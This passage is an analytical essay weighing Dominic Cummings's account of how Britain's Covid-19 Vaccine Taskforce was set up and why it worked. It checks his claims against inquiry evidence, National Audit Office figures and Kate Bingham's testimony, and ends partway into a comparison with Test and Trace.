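# Dominic Cummings on the Vaccine Taskforce as a Model for Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce

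## How the Vaccine Taskforce was set up, in Cummings's account

The British government created the Vaccine Taskforce in spring 2020 to secure Covid-19 vaccines for the United Kingdom. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology venture capitalist, chaired it from May to December that year and reported to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, helped set it up. He has since argued that the vaccine programme worked because No. 10, the prime minister's office, took it away from the health department and freed it from normal procedure. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, by its chair, Lady Hallett, names the taskforce as one of several causes of the success. Cummings's argument matters for artificial intelligence because Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and said it had modelled it on Bingham's.

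Cummings has given his account three times. The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021) is the transcript of a session with MPs on 17 March 2021, which was mostly about research funding and covered the taskforce only in passing. On 26 May he answered questions on the pandemic for most of a day, and that transcript, the Health and Social Care Committee and Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021), has a whole section on vaccines. The third account is written. Cummings (2023), *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry*, is over a hundred pages long and relies in places on the May 2021 transcript, because he says his memory was better then. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent accounts would be.

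### Who was in charge of what

Two departments had a claim to responsibility for vaccines. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), under Matt Hancock, ran health policy and would ordinarily have bought them. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), under Alok Sharma, dealt with research funding and industry. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, belonged to neither department and had led research and development at the drug company GSK. The Cabinet Secretary, Sir Mark Sedwill, was the most senior official in Whitehall, meaning the central departments and the permanent civil service that staffs them.

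British ministers answer to Parliament for their departments and might have to resign over the work of their civil servants, but they cannot dismiss those officials. They can fire only special advisers, the political staff they bring in themselves. Cummings told MPs in May 2021 that only the Cabinet Secretary could remove a senior official, and would do so only if the prime minister told him to.

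Cummings's own position was also odd, because no official reported to him and he could not give officials orders. He could only make requests, which carried as much weight as people thought he had with Johnson. In the 2023 statement, he says his influence in 2020 was greatest from roughly 14 March to mid-May, almost exactly the weeks in which the taskforce took shape.

### February to April 2020

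Cummings writes that the advice to No. 10 in January and February was that a vaccine had almost no chance of arriving in time to matter in 2020. But from late February, several people told him that Britain needed a "Manhattan Project for vaccines". One was Marc Warner, who ran the AI company Faculty and was talking to people in Silicon Valley. Cummings told MPs that calls came in March from Bill Gates and "that kind of network". They thought that the new messenger RNA vaccines, which companies had designed within hours in January, might be ready far sooner than usual.

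Gates and the others also advised paying for trials, manufacturing and logistics at the same time, before anyone knew whether a vaccine worked. Cummings calls this concurrency. A government normally waits for trial results before it pays for factories, and for factories before it plans distribution. If every vaccine failed, the state would have spent billions and have nothing to show for it, but Gates and the others, like Vallance and his team, thought a working vaccine was worth so much that even a modest chance of one justified the risk. Cummings says he proposed a big push on vaccines to Johnson on 14 March, as part of the "Plan B" that was to replace the official plan of a single wave of infection ending in herd immunity by September.

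On 24 March Vallance texted Cummings that he wanted to set up a taskforce and that it could not all sit in DHSC. He asked whether Cummings would support it. Cummings replied "definitely" and took the idea to Sedwill.

By Cummings's account, the taskforce was kept out of DHSC because the department was in such a bad state. In March 2021 he called it "a smoking ruin" in its procurement, especially of protective equipment for medical staff, and he also complained of blockages in funding for Covid drugs. He said Sedwill needed little persuading, having sat through the April meetings on the department's problems. His most specific charge, made to MPs in May 2021, was that DHSC had been about to sign a "duff" version of a contract for the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, which left Britain's rights to the vaccine in doubt, and that Vallance stepped in and fixed it. In 2023 he told what seems to be the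 same story, this time saying that Hancock had been trying to sign the contract, and added that he did not remember the details.

The department disagreed, replying that it had "worked to get the Vaccines Taskforce established" and that this was a team effort, ITV News reported in *Dominic Cummings*. According to the same report, Hancock had already claimed credit for ordering 100 million doses of the Oxford vaccine when officials advised 30 million. Stone (2021) reported in *Dominic Cummings blasts Matt Hancock's department as a 'smoking ruin'* that Downing Street also defended DHSC and described the department and the NHS as central to the rollout. Neither reply addressed the state of the department's buying in spring 2020.

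The plan moved faster after Vallance's text than Cummings's account suggests, and it went through BEIS. Sharma told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that Vallance and Sir Mark Walport, the head of the main public research funder, UKRI, approached him on 26 March and that he gave his written support the same day. Counsel to the Inquiry traced the idea to the head of the BioIndustry Association, a trade body, who had asked Vallance that month for a taskforce with a link to central government. On 26 March Cummings was working on a related problem, UKRI's paperwork. He asked Sharma to press Walport to cut it, and to put the request in writing so that Walport would be protected when people complained.

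By early April, a taskforce of a kind existed. Bingham (2025), in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, describes a small group of BEIS civil servants with little knowledge of the drug industry, and an advisory board of outside experts, including Bingham, that met the group by video every two weeks. The UK government's *Vaccine Taskforce Aims* (2020), last updated on 6 April, already covers faster development, the likelihood that most candidates would fail, and support for mass production.

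Cummings says the decision to stay out of the European Commission's joint vaccine plan was also made in this period, though he gives no date. The first advice to No. 10 was to join. When he and others looked at the plan, they saw meetings, consultants and slide decks, but no sign of parallel building. He told Sedwill that Britain had left the EU and should run its own programme, outside normal Whitehall processes. Some officials objected that nobody would blame the government if it joined the European scheme and that failed, but that it would be a political disaster if Britain went alone and failed. Cummings saw this as a textbook case of officials protecting themselves. He maintains that going alone was the right bet given the odds at the time, and would have been even if every British vaccine had failed.

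On 16 April he emailed Sedwill, Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer. He asked for very fast funding decisions, for people who could remove an obstacle in less than 24 hours, and for work on domestic manufacturing and distribution to begin at once. He wanted the group to find a leader, and he wanted a named individual directly responsible for each piece of work. He also complained of "invisible delays", meaning hold-ups that No. 10 discovered only weeks after they had done their damage. Sharma officially launched the taskforce the next day, with Vallance and the deputy chief medical officer, Jonathan Van-Tam, in charge. The email came too late to be the origin of the taskforce, so any effect it had would be in the changes made the following month.

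### The decision and the terms of May 2020

Johnson had nearly died of Covid in April. Cummings told MPs that he, Vallance and Sedwill went to Johnson when he returned to work and said that vaccines could not stay with DHSC, and that Johnson decided "in 90 seconds". According to the 2023 statement, the real decision came in a quick, informal talk in Johnson's office with only a handful of people present, partly about how to handle Hancock, who worried that the change would look like a demotion.

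In both versions Cummings describes this as the decision to create the taskforce, which cannot be quite right, because Johnson returned to work on 27 April, ten days after Sharma launched it. Johnson must have approved the second version of the taskforce, with an outside chair who answered to him. Cummings lists the conditions he pressed on Johnson: the chair should report to the prime minister and pick her own team, procurement rules should not bind her, and Johnson should take responsibility for any judicial review (a court case challenging whether the government had acted lawfully). Manufacturing and logistics were to start alongside the science, BEIS would take on administrative work in place of DHSC, and the Treasury would have to authorise the unusual arrangement.

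Hancock offered Bingham the unpaid post on Johnson's behalf on 5 May. She accepted the next day, on condition that she had a clear mandate, a direct line to the prime minister, a home in BEIS with rapid decisions, a dedicated budget, a six-month term, and the right to approve all communications in advance. Two people thus take credit for the direct line to Johnson, and both accounts can be true. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that she had seen the tension between the two departments and expected ministers and officials to interfere without direct access to Johnson. It is less clear how her name came up. She understands that Whitehall had drawn up a broad list and that Johnson largely made the choice, without open competition. She had been at university with him, though she says they were not very close.

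In messages to colleagues in No. 10 on 10 May, Cummings said he wanted a much bigger budget. He also wanted Bingham to be able to talk to people who understood the field and then hand out £200 million, £80 million or £20 million on the spot. He thought DHSC and BEIS could offer expertise but should have no part in clearing the funds. Instead, Bingham's steering group could only make recommendations, while a committee of ministers took the large spending decisions and BEIS officials took the smaller ones. In the 2023 statement, Cummings describes a more modest demand, for authority to spend without clearance from Hancock, which is closer to what happened.

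He also wrote in his message of needing "treatments by autumn", and it was not yet settled whether Bingham would cover drugs as well as vaccines. The agenda for her first meeting, on 11 May, was titled "Vaccine and Therapeutics Taskforce". She found what she called "open warfare" between BEIS and DHSC over early drug trials and decided to keep out of it, except on antibodies for people whom vaccines could not protect. In an email of 11 May 2020, which the Inquiry later published, Vallance agreed that they should "leave the phase 2 stuff alone" (Vallance 2025, *Kate Bingham appointment letter*).

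On 13 May Cummings met Bingham and Vallance to discuss the taskforce. Vallance described the obstacles, including the "incredibly obstructive" process at the National Institute for Health Research, which funds and organises clinical trials. Johnson met Bingham the same day. That evening a No. 10 official wrote to the private offices of both departments to settle who was responsible for what. *Vaccines responsibilities and taskforce* (Beynon, 2025) set out that the taskforce would report to the prime minister and that Sharma would be the single departmental minister responsible for vaccines. Sedwill sent Bingham her letter of appointment on 15 May, and she started the next day.

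### The credit he claims

Cummings credits Vallance with the idea, and told MPs that he deserved "absolutely massive, enormous credit". He said that Vallance was, as far as he knew, the first senior official to have it, and that the others he knew to be discussing it were outside government. Alexandra Jones, the BEIS director who led the original team, also called it Vallance's idea in her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Cummings says that he himself backed Vallance, brought in Sedwill, argued against the European scheme, pressed the terms on Johnson and promised Bingham that No. 10 would help her against resistance in Whitehall.

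After that, he writes, he "did not have much to do with it". He usually left alone whatever was going well and asked people to come to him if they got stuck. He thought contracts improved once BEIS handled them, and he reports a consensus among officials that Sharma did a good job. Balls made a similar point in *Dominic Cummings's return will worry No. 10* after the March 2021 session, writing that Hancock had often spoken publicly about vaccines but many of the ministers who mattered were in the business department.

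### What he thinks went wrong

Cummings's chief regret is that No. 10 did not start sooner. The messenger RNA vaccine existed in January, so the meeting held in April could have taken place then. He estimates that starting in January would have brought the timetable forward by about three months and made a substantial difference to the second wave in the winter of 2020–21. He admits he was partly to blame. On 25 January he asked Hancock about pandemic preparations, was assured that full plans were in place, and failed to follow up.

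The three-month figure is a guess, and probably too high. An earlier taskforce could have paid for factories and reserved doses sooner, but it would not have run the companies' trials. Some of the work had also begun without a taskforce. Bingham told the Inquiry that British manufacturers organised themselves in February 2020 to prepare for mass production, with no contract or request from government.

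His other proposal was for human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose instead of waiting for them to catch the disease in daily life, and so get an answer much sooner. Cummings described to MPs a version in which the government would pay 5,000 or 10,000 people to take part, vaccinate only some of them, and pay perhaps £1 million to the family of anyone who died. He was sure that this could have allowed people to be vaccinated by September 2020. By 2023 he was calling the practical and ethical case "unanswerable", though by his own account nobody in government had properly discussed the scheme. He could not remember who had suggested it to him, and he considers it one of the things he should have pushed harder.

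Cummings has changed his mind about the treatment of Bingham. In autumn 2020 she faced hostile stories in the press, some of which allegedly came from No. 10. Greg Clark, who chaired the May 2021 hearing, put it to Cummings that No. 10 had kept silent until she threatened to defend herself in a round of broadcast interviews. Cummings answered that, as far as he knew, No. 10 had always supported her, though he vaguely remembered her calling Johnson to complain. He said officials had told him that most of the briefing came from the health department (DHSC), but nobody ever found out for certain. In the 2023 statement, after seeing news stories about the book she had since published, he wrote that No. 10 might have done more for her and called her "clearly the victim" of hostile stories that DHSC had fed to the press. He offered no new evidence for now stating his earlier suspicion about DHSC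 as fact. Bingham is kinder to Johnson in her own statement, saying he gave her "consistent and strong personal support" throughout.

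## Why Cummings says it worked, and why he says it did not last

Cummings attributes the taskforce's success mainly to its design. He also credits the decision to stay out of the European scheme and the choice of a head who knew the field, but he most often discusses how No. 10 arranged power around her. Each part of that arrangement removed an obstacle he had met elsewhere in Whitehall in 2020.

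### The parts of the design

In an email of April 2020 about protective equipment, Cummings complained that "20 people can say no but nobody can say yes". A purchase could stall at the health department, the Cabinet Office or the Treasury, and nobody had to answer for the delay. The Vaccine Taskforce had one head, who could push a decision through and would take the blame if it failed. Cummings told the Health and Social Care Committee and the Science and Technology Committee in May 2021 that everyone on the team knew they worked for Bingham, not for Hancock or the Cabinet Secretary.

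Cummings borrowed the principle of "always keeping authority and responsibility together" from General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Groves wrote in his memoir that the project's chain of command had no precedent and changed with conditions, but that this principle never changed. Isegoria's blog post *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025) reproduces the passage. Responsibility means having to answer for the result, and authority means control of the staff, money and decisions that produce it. When the two are separated, a head can be blamed for delays she has no power to end, or can make bad decisions without having to answer for them. In *Dominic Cummings - COVID, Brexit, & Fixing Western Governance*, a November 2023 interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cummings said that the whole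 British system of government rests on the opposite principle.

Cummings also admires how Groves spent money. He told the Science and Technology Committee in March 2021 that Groves had handed out about 2% of American GDP, often on a handshake, and that Congress later found no corruption. The 2% figure is too high, since the whole project cost about $2 billion, or roughly 1% of one year's GDP. A secret wartime programme is also a poor test of whether such spending is safe, because hardly anyone outside it could check the spending at the time.

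Bingham's direct line to the prime minister dealt with disputes between departments, none of which could overrule the others. Cummings gives the example of a meeting on 26 March 2020, where officials said that protective equipment was coming from China by sea and would arrive in the summer, after the peak of the first wave. He told them to hire idle airliners instead, and when they worried about breaking rules, he said that Johnson would authorise it personally. But such a fix works only if the problem reaches No. 10 and somebody there has time for it. Cummings calls this "a big bottleneck" and suspects that it slowed or stopped many things he never heard about. A direct line helps a programme by giving it priority over others, so it would help much less if fifty programmes had one.

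Cummings says Whitehall promotes almost entirely from within and hardly ever removes anyone for doing a job badly, so in 2020 its senior people had little practice at judging staff and replacing them quickly. Bingham could pick her own team, but Cummings told the two committees that No. 10 would have replaced her with "a click of the fingers" if she had turned out to be no good. In his scheme, the prime minister controls her through the power to dismiss her and does not need to approve each step in advance.

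The exemptions from normal hiring, procurement and Treasury approval were meant to save time. Cummings told the Dwarkesh Podcast that officials once described to his team a data project that had taken two and a half years. He said the work itself took eight to twelve weeks, and people spent the rest of the time emailing each other about legal permissions. The Treasury's and the Cabinet Office's spending rules also often contradicted each other. He says officials at a meeting in June 2020 blamed European Union law, which still applied in Britain, for about 75% of the government's procurement problems.

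Cummings concedes that the rush of 2020, when rules were waived, brought "a lot of waste and blunders" along with the gains. At the May 2021 hearing, the MP Zarah Sultana raised a £70 million contract with a jeweller for sterile gowns, almost all of them unusable because the contract had not asked for double packaging. Cummings answered that Britain had no legal emergency procedure and no officials trained to run one. He wanted a law that would let either Parliament, by a vote, or the prime minister switch the government from its usual process of six to twelve months to a fast one. The gown contract fits his view that an exemption needs a competent person in charge, but it is also the kind of mistake that ordinary checks are meant to prevent.

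Officials also feared judicial review, because they could not predict what a court might think of a hurried decision years later. In March 2020, without following the usual process, No. 10 bought polling from Hanbury, a firm Cummings had worked with in the 2019 election. The High Court ruled this unlawful because it looked biased, but the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling. Cummings says managers took officials off urgent testing work in the autumn to prepare evidence for this case and others.

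His remedy was to tell officials that the prime minister would take legal responsibility. This shifted the blame, because an official could now say that Johnson had ordered the purchase. The promise could not make an unlawful purchase lawful, and it did not shift any legal penalty, since challengers bring a judicial review against the government, not the official who signed the contract.

### Paying for factories early

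Blame matters most for parallel building, which Cummings told the two committees looks "completely crazy" in normal government accounting. He justifies it by its expected return, the average over all possible outcomes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that factories cost £2 billion, the vaccine has a 20% chance of working, and getting it three months sooner is worth £30 billion in lives and economic activity. A government that waits for the trial results will spend the £2 billion only if the vaccine works, so building early costs extra only if the vaccine fails. The expected extra cost is 80% of £2 billion, or £1.6 billion. The expected gain is 20% of £30 billion, or £6 billion, so the average net gain from building early is £4.4 billion.

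Building early would be worthwhile even if the vaccine were much less likely to work. If p is the chance that it works, the expected gain equals the expected loss when p × 30 = (1 − p) × 2, which gives p = 2/32, or 6.25%. The government should build early if the chance is any higher than that.

This result depends mostly on the £30 billion figure. If three months were worth only £100 million, as they might be for an ordinary purchase, the vaccine would need a better than 95% chance of working, and the usual habit of waiting would be right. The argument therefore applies to emergencies and does not show that normal procurement is irrational. The example also assumes that building factories early brings the vaccine forward by three months, which it would not do if the trials caused the delay. But it may understate the case for building early, because it treats the factories as worthless if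 the vaccine fails, when they might be able to make a different one.

An official could accept all these figures and still refuse to approve the factories. If she approves them, there is an 80% chance they will stand empty, and MPs and newspapers will want to know who wasted £2 billion. If she waits and the vaccine works, it arrives three months late and people die unnecessarily, but nobody can say which people, and she has followed normal procedure. Cummings calls these incentives "highly asymmetric" because officials' careers gain nothing from a sensible risk and suffer when one goes wrong. She would probably still refuse if the vaccine had a 50% chance of working.

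Telling such an official to be bolder would change little. Someone who can survive the blame has to accept it before the money is spent, and in Cummings's design that was the prime minister.

### How the exemptions lapse

Cummings thinks this dependence on one person is also why the taskforce did not last. A special unit can lose its exemptions without anyone deciding to abolish it. As he described it to the Dwarkesh Podcast, the Cabinet Office points out that the unit was excused from the hiring rules because of the extraordinary summer of 2020, which is over, so it should follow them again. The Treasury says the same about the spending rules. Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they put the unit back under everything No. 10 created it to avoid. Cummings thinks that this happens automatically unless the prime minister forbids it, and that the people running the unit must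 be able to call on the prime minister's authority.

His best story about this concerns rapid testing in September 2020, when he was still in No. 10. The team building the mass testing programme, led by a former commander of the SAS, Britain's special forces regiment, told him that officials were making them follow the normal hiring rules. He and the new Cabinet Secretary called the officials responsible to the Cabinet table, including the Cabinet Office's heads of human resources and of commercial work. The two men told the officials that another wave could kill thousands and that the team must be free to hire whom it liked and ignore the procurement rules. They said Johnson would take legal responsibility, and the officials nodded.

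Cummings writes that after the first meeting "nothing happened." Over the next few days the team kept reporting the same obstruction, so he and the Cabinet Secretary summoned the same people again. In the podcast interview he added that the rules gave way only when he threatened to have Johnson start firing senior people in the Cabinet Office. His written account of the second meeting does not include that threat.

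The story comes from Cummings alone, and the officials might tell it differently. The procurement rules were law, which a spoken assurance could not repeal. An official who kept applying them may have been protecting herself, or may have doubted that anyone had the power to waive them. Either explanation supports his narrower point that an exemption that exists only as an instruction from No. 10 needs someone there to keep enforcing it.

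Smaller cases follow the same pattern. Researchers applying for public money for pure mathematics had to fill in a form predicting the impact of their work, which Cummings thought absurd. He told the Science and Technology Committee that it took him 18 months to get rid of the form, and that it came back twice after officials had said it was gone. He also set up a data science team in No. 10, and told MPs in May 2021 that nobody in their right mind would get rid of it. By his account, Liz Truss moved the team out of the building on her first day as prime minister in 2022, so one prime minister's protection may not last under the next.

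His evidence about the taskforce itself is weaker, because he had left No. 10 in November 2020. In May 2021 he told the two committees that since Bingham's departure the "normal entropy process of Whitehall" had taken hold, and that the taskforce was not thinking aggressively enough about new variants. He said he had heard this from senior people and could not give details. In 2023 he wrote that the government had turned the taskforce "back into a normal Whitehall agency" in 2021. In the interview a few weeks later he said instead that officials had "basically closed" it.

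Cummings thinks the government should instead have strengthened the taskforce and had it work on vaccines that stop transmission, including nasal ones. He says he warned MPs about variants and that omicron, which spread in late 2021, proved him right. Omicron did show that a dangerous variant could appear, but it is much harder to say whether a stronger taskforce would have had a better vaccine ready, because someone would first have had to develop it.

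### Protecting special units or replacing departments

Cummings draws two conclusions, and the evidence is stronger for one than the other. The more modest conclusion is that a special unit needs protection that lasts beyond the emergency. In the 2023 statement he asks for a permanent vaccine taskforce to work with other countries and prepare for future pandemics and engineered bioweapons, including ones designed with AI. He had made a similar case in March 2021 for ARIA, a new research funding agency he had promoted in government. He told the Science and Technology Committee that there was no point creating it inside UKRI, the existing research funder, because it would pick up UKRI's bureaucracy.

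ARIA also shows why lasting protection is hard to get. Cummings says the Treasury objected in autumn 2020 to writing the agency's freedoms into law, because every other public body would then want the same. That concern was fair, since most organisations can give a reason to be exempt from the rules. The government still published a Bill to create the agency.

At that session Cummings proposed keeping and improving the existing system of research funding, with a small agency outside it, though he mentioned that he personally favoured more fundamental changes to Whitehall. He went much further in the 2023 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast. Asked about the Ministry of Defence, he said that trying to reform its procurement from inside was hopeless. He said a government should build a new procurement system alongside the old one, then close the old one and get rid of 95% to 99% of the people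 involved. In an August 2025 essay on how to control No. 10, which he lists in *Q&A*, Cummings uses the term "regime completeness" for the related idea that some reforms cannot succeed alone because the rest of government will undo them.

If ordinary departments always absorb the special units among them, replacing the departments does look like the answer. But Cummings also believes that all bureaucracies end up working for themselves, and that the replacements would soon behave much like the old ones. He therefore wants governments to keep closing institutions and founding new ones indefinitely, and wants the public and the country's elites to come to accept this as normal. A prime minister would have to choose what to close each time, against the resistance Cummings describes, because by his own argument nobody else could.

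The taskforce offers little support for replacing whole departments, because No. 10 took one job away from the health department and left the department in place. Freedman (2022), in *What Dominic Cummings Gets Wrong*, objects that the successes Cummings admires are typically long, highly technical programmes with little public scrutiny, in which politicians do little more than approve the funding. None is a major social reform, which Freedman sees as a warning that what Cummings wants may be impossible in a British democracy. This objection applies less to a permanent vaccine unit, which has a technical job, than to a plan to replace whole departments, where ministers also have to settle arguments about who gets what.

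## Does the record show that bypassing Whitehall made the difference?

By 8 December 2020, the day the NHS gave its first dose, the Vaccine Taskforce had signed contracts for 267 million doses of five vaccines, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. These figures come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), an early study by Parliament's spending watchdog. AstraZeneca was to supply 100 million doses of the Oxford vaccine, Valneva and Novavax 60 million each, Pfizer 40 million and Moderna 7 million. If all five vaccines had worked, there would have been enough to give everyone in the country four doses.

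The government had agreed to pay £914 million of this up front, before the regulator had approved any of the vaccines. If a vaccine failed, the government would recover the whole payment under only one contract, and part of it under two others. In June 2020, BEIS estimated the chance of getting a successful vaccine to the public on schedule at 26% to 77%, and the benefits at £11 billion to £231 billion. Suppose success brought only £11 billion and used up the taskforce's whole £5.2 billion budget, while failure lost the full £914 million. At a 26% chance of success, the average gain would be about £0.8 billion, not counting money lost on factories that couldn't be reused. So Cummings's case for paying early holds even on the department's most pessimistic figures.

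Britain approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December and began using it six days later. The United States began on 14 December and most of the European Union on 27 December. All three had ordered this vaccine, so they started on different dates mostly because their regulators worked at different speeds. The gap grew much larger over the following months. By the end of March 2021, almost half of the British population had received a first dose, compared with roughly three in ten Americans and little more than one in ten people in the EU. This was partly because Britain delayed second doses so that more people could have a first.

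Vaccination may have prevented as many as 128,000 deaths by the end of September 2021, according to an official estimate in the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022). But without the taskforce, vaccines would probably still have arrived, only later or in smaller quantities. The taskforce itself therefore saved only some fraction of those lives, and that number is much harder to estimate.

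### A faster route through the same system

The taskforce remained within Whitehall as part of BEIS. Bingham reported to Johnson and set the strategy, but a civil servant, Nick Elliott, was formally responsible for the taskforce's performance. He reported to BEIS's accounting officer, the official personally accountable to Parliament for the department's spending. BEIS settled the details of Elliott's role only in November 2020, the month of the fifth contract.

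The taskforce's division of roles is hard to reconcile with the principle of keeping authority and responsibility together. The prime minister listened to Bingham, Elliott was formally responsible, and ministers controlled the money. The staff may well have felt that they worked for Bingham, as Cummings told MPs, but no document gave her the powers that Groves had over the Manhattan Project.

The government also kept most of the usual approvals and made them quicker, as the National Audit Office found:

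| | Usual BEIS process | Vaccine Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Written case for the spending | Full business case | Full business case |
| Spending limit set by the Treasury | £70 million per investment | £150 million per investment |
| Cabinet Office approval for commercial deals | Above £10 million | Above £50 million |
| Time for BEIS's investment committee to decide | Four weeks | Seven to nine days |
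| Approval above the spending limit | Treasury, then the relevant ministers | One panel of four ministers |

The panel approved every vaccine contract. Hancock, the health secretary, was one of its four members, so he lost control of vaccine buying but kept a say in each deal. Anything novel or contentious still needed the Treasury's approval, whatever it cost. In June 2020 BEIS asked for £300 million to manufacture antibody treatments, but the Treasury left that money out of the business case it approved.

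The new timetable saved about three weeks on each large decision, which was useful when many countries were competing for the same doses. But BEIS had also shortened its timetable for Brexit projects, and the Treasury raised the spending limit only in September, after the AstraZeneca contract. Bingham got the direct line and the base in BEIS that Cummings had pressed Johnson for, but she got a quicker version of the spending rules instead of the exemption he wanted.

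Civil servants filled about three-fifths of the taskforce's 202 full-time posts. In her Oxford lecture *From Wartime to Peacetime*, Bingham (2021) called Elliott "brilliant" and praised Ruth Todd, who ran the programme, and Madelaine McTernan, who led the negotiations with the companies. Elliott had worked with both women in defence and brought them in. Bingham said that civil servants handled project management and daily spending, and that "ministers, and only ministers, took procurement decisions". She called the arrangements a radical departure from normal practice, but one that respected the principles of the civil service.

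### What others contributed

Lady Hallett's statement for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists six causes of the vaccine programme's success. Two of them, the taskforce and the government's willingness to pay before it knew the results, are part of the model Cummings describes. The others are decades of research, Britain's science and clinical trials, existing expert networks, and the medicines regulator, the MHRA.

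Oxford had a head start because its scientists had already worked on a vaccine for MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. Bingham says they designed and developed the Covid vaccine in 65 days. AstraZeneca and Oxford announced their partnership on 30 April, five days before Hancock offered her the job of chairing the taskforce. Preparing to manufacture vaccines while they were still being developed also began in an ordinary department, BEIS, which according to the National Audit Office had planned to spend up to £328 million on vaccine manufacturing before the taskforce existed.

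The factories were the least successful part of the plan. BEIS committed £93 million to a new manufacturing centre near Oxford, hoping to open it in summer 2021 instead of summer 2022. By August 2020 it expected the centre to be fully working in early 2022, only two or three months ahead of the original date. It announced another £38 million for a temporary facility to produce 40 million doses by December 2020, then decided it no longer needed the facility. The first Pfizer doses came from Belgium, so building factories in Britain did not affect when they arrived. Britain got them early because the taskforce had ordered them.

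However, Oxford's work cannot explain this order. Relying on the Oxford vaccine alone would have left the government with nothing to give people until January 2021, and in serious trouble if that vaccine had failed. The taskforce's most distinctive achievement was buying several other vaccines before they were proven.

Vallance's years in the drug industry also mattered, because he saw that Whitehall lacked the skills to do this. Bingham calls it "sheer good luck" that the government had a chief scientific adviser with that background. The regulator helped by reviewing trial data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete file. It then approved the Pfizer vaccine under an emergency power to allow temporary supply. EU law gave member states the same power, so this part of Britain's lead did not depend on Brexit or on the taskforce.

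DHSC and the NHS remained responsible for vaccinating people. Sir Simon Stevens, the head of the NHS in England, told the Public Accounts Committee's *Covid-19* (2021) hearing in January that NHS staff had given about 1.1 million doses in the first three weeks and another 1.2 million in the past week. He attributed the speed to more supply, sites and vaccinators, and said the taskforce had done "a fantastic job" on supply. The National Audit Office's *The roll out of the COVID-19 vaccine in England* reports that 85% of adults had received two doses by the end of October 2021. Much of the success therefore came from the part of government that Cummings wanted to keep away from vaccines.

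Separating the buyers from the people who would deliver the vaccines caused problems. The Pfizer vaccine had to be kept between −80°C and −60°C, came in packs of 975 doses and lasted only five days after thawing, so the choice of vaccine determined what sort of clinic could use it. Yet Public Health England complained that after changes in June 2020, the taskforce's senior boards lacked people with experience of running vaccination programmes. The National Audit Office found that such people had regular senior representation only from September. By August, DHSC and two of its agencies had each set up their own board for the rollout. Hancock then put one NHS official in charge of it, a remedy much like the one Cummings had recommended for buying vaccines.

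### Bingham's explanation

Like Cummings, Bingham says that officials were obsessed with avoiding personal blame and that Johnson's authority was essential. She says officials often warned her that following an unusual path could lead to parliamentary inquiries. But she puts much more weight on the shortage of expertise. She says BEIS staff were clever and hard-working but knew too little about the drug industry to judge a vaccine company's promises or challenge her team's advice.

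Her approach to choosing vaccines shows why this mattered. The government started with about 190 candidates and first removed those that could not begin trials in 2020, which left around 50. It then cut the list to 23 based on the likely immune response and whether each company could deliver, and began detailed checks on 12. The taskforce eventually chose seven vaccines of four types.

Bingham says the expert consensus gave each vaccine candidate about a 15% chance of working. If the seven vaccines' chances were independent, the probability that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.85⁷, or about 68%. But two vaccines of the same type might fail for the same reason. If each of the four types succeeded or failed as a whole, the probability would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. On that assumption, it would be only 15% with seven vaccines of a single type. Spreading the money across types was therefore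 worth more than just buying more vaccines, but somebody had to know which types were likely to fail together and which companies could make the vaccines.

All seven eventually worked, although Sanofi and GSK had to rework theirs and won approval only in late 2022. This may show that the team chose well, but it may also show that the experts were too pessimistic about this virus, which Bingham describes as a fortunate enemy because it mutated slowly.

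Britain was also a small customer compared with the United States and the EU, so Bingham tried to make it the best customer. The taskforce helped companies expand production and created an NHS register of people willing to join trials. More than 500,000 signed up, so companies could recruit volunteers quickly. This work required people the industry knew and trusted, and it is difficult to see how waiving procurement rules could have replaced them.

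Bingham's best evidence for Cummings's view is a deal that failed. The taskforce had found a North American company that could make vaccine proteins in plants within six weeks, and introduced it to a British partner. During the talks, officials said the deal must follow the normal, non-pandemic procurement process. They asked for what Bingham calls "literally thousands of forms", and the deal collapsed. Bingham blames the process, but also says that officials did not understand the technology well enough to see what they were losing. Even experts would have lost the deal if they had been made to follow the same process.

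Bingham offers some independent support for Cummings's claim that the taskforce later declined. DHSC took over responsibility for the taskforce from BEIS in August 2021. Later that year the government cancelled its contract with Valneva, three weeks before trial results showed that the company's vaccine was effective. The government alleged a breach of contract, which Bingham thinks was a way to avoid paying Valneva's costs. Cancelling the order may still have been sensible, since Britain had plenty of vaccine by then, and Bingham accepts that this was an understandable view. She complains that officials had gone back to treating companies with suspicion.

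She and Cummings disagree most about the remedy. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 4 Public Hearing on 21 January 2025* (2025), she criticised how Whitehall moves people between posts and fails to build expertise. In her lecture she had proposed that half of new recruits should have degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and that officials should spend at least two years in industry or running services before promotion. If she is right that the permanent civil service can be improved this way, Whitehall could eventually do this sort of work without being bypassed, although she also wanted a pandemic expert from the private sector with the prime minister's authority.

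### Other programmes that went round the rules

On 5 May 2020, the day Bingham received her offer, Johnson phoned Baroness (Dido) Harding and asked her to lead what was then called the Test and Trace Taskforce, as she told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Harding had run the telecoms company TalkTalk and chaired NHS Improvement, a health service regulator. Like Bingham, she was a civil service outsider whom the prime minister had picked for an urgent job. She reported to him and to the Cabinet Secretary, though her organisation sat within a department, in this case DHSC.

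She also had far more money. Hallett's *Module 5 Report* (2026) puts purchases for Test and Trace at more than £25 billion. Yet the Public Accounts Committee concluded in October 2021 that the programme had failed in its main objective of helping to break chains of infection and let people return to a more normal life.

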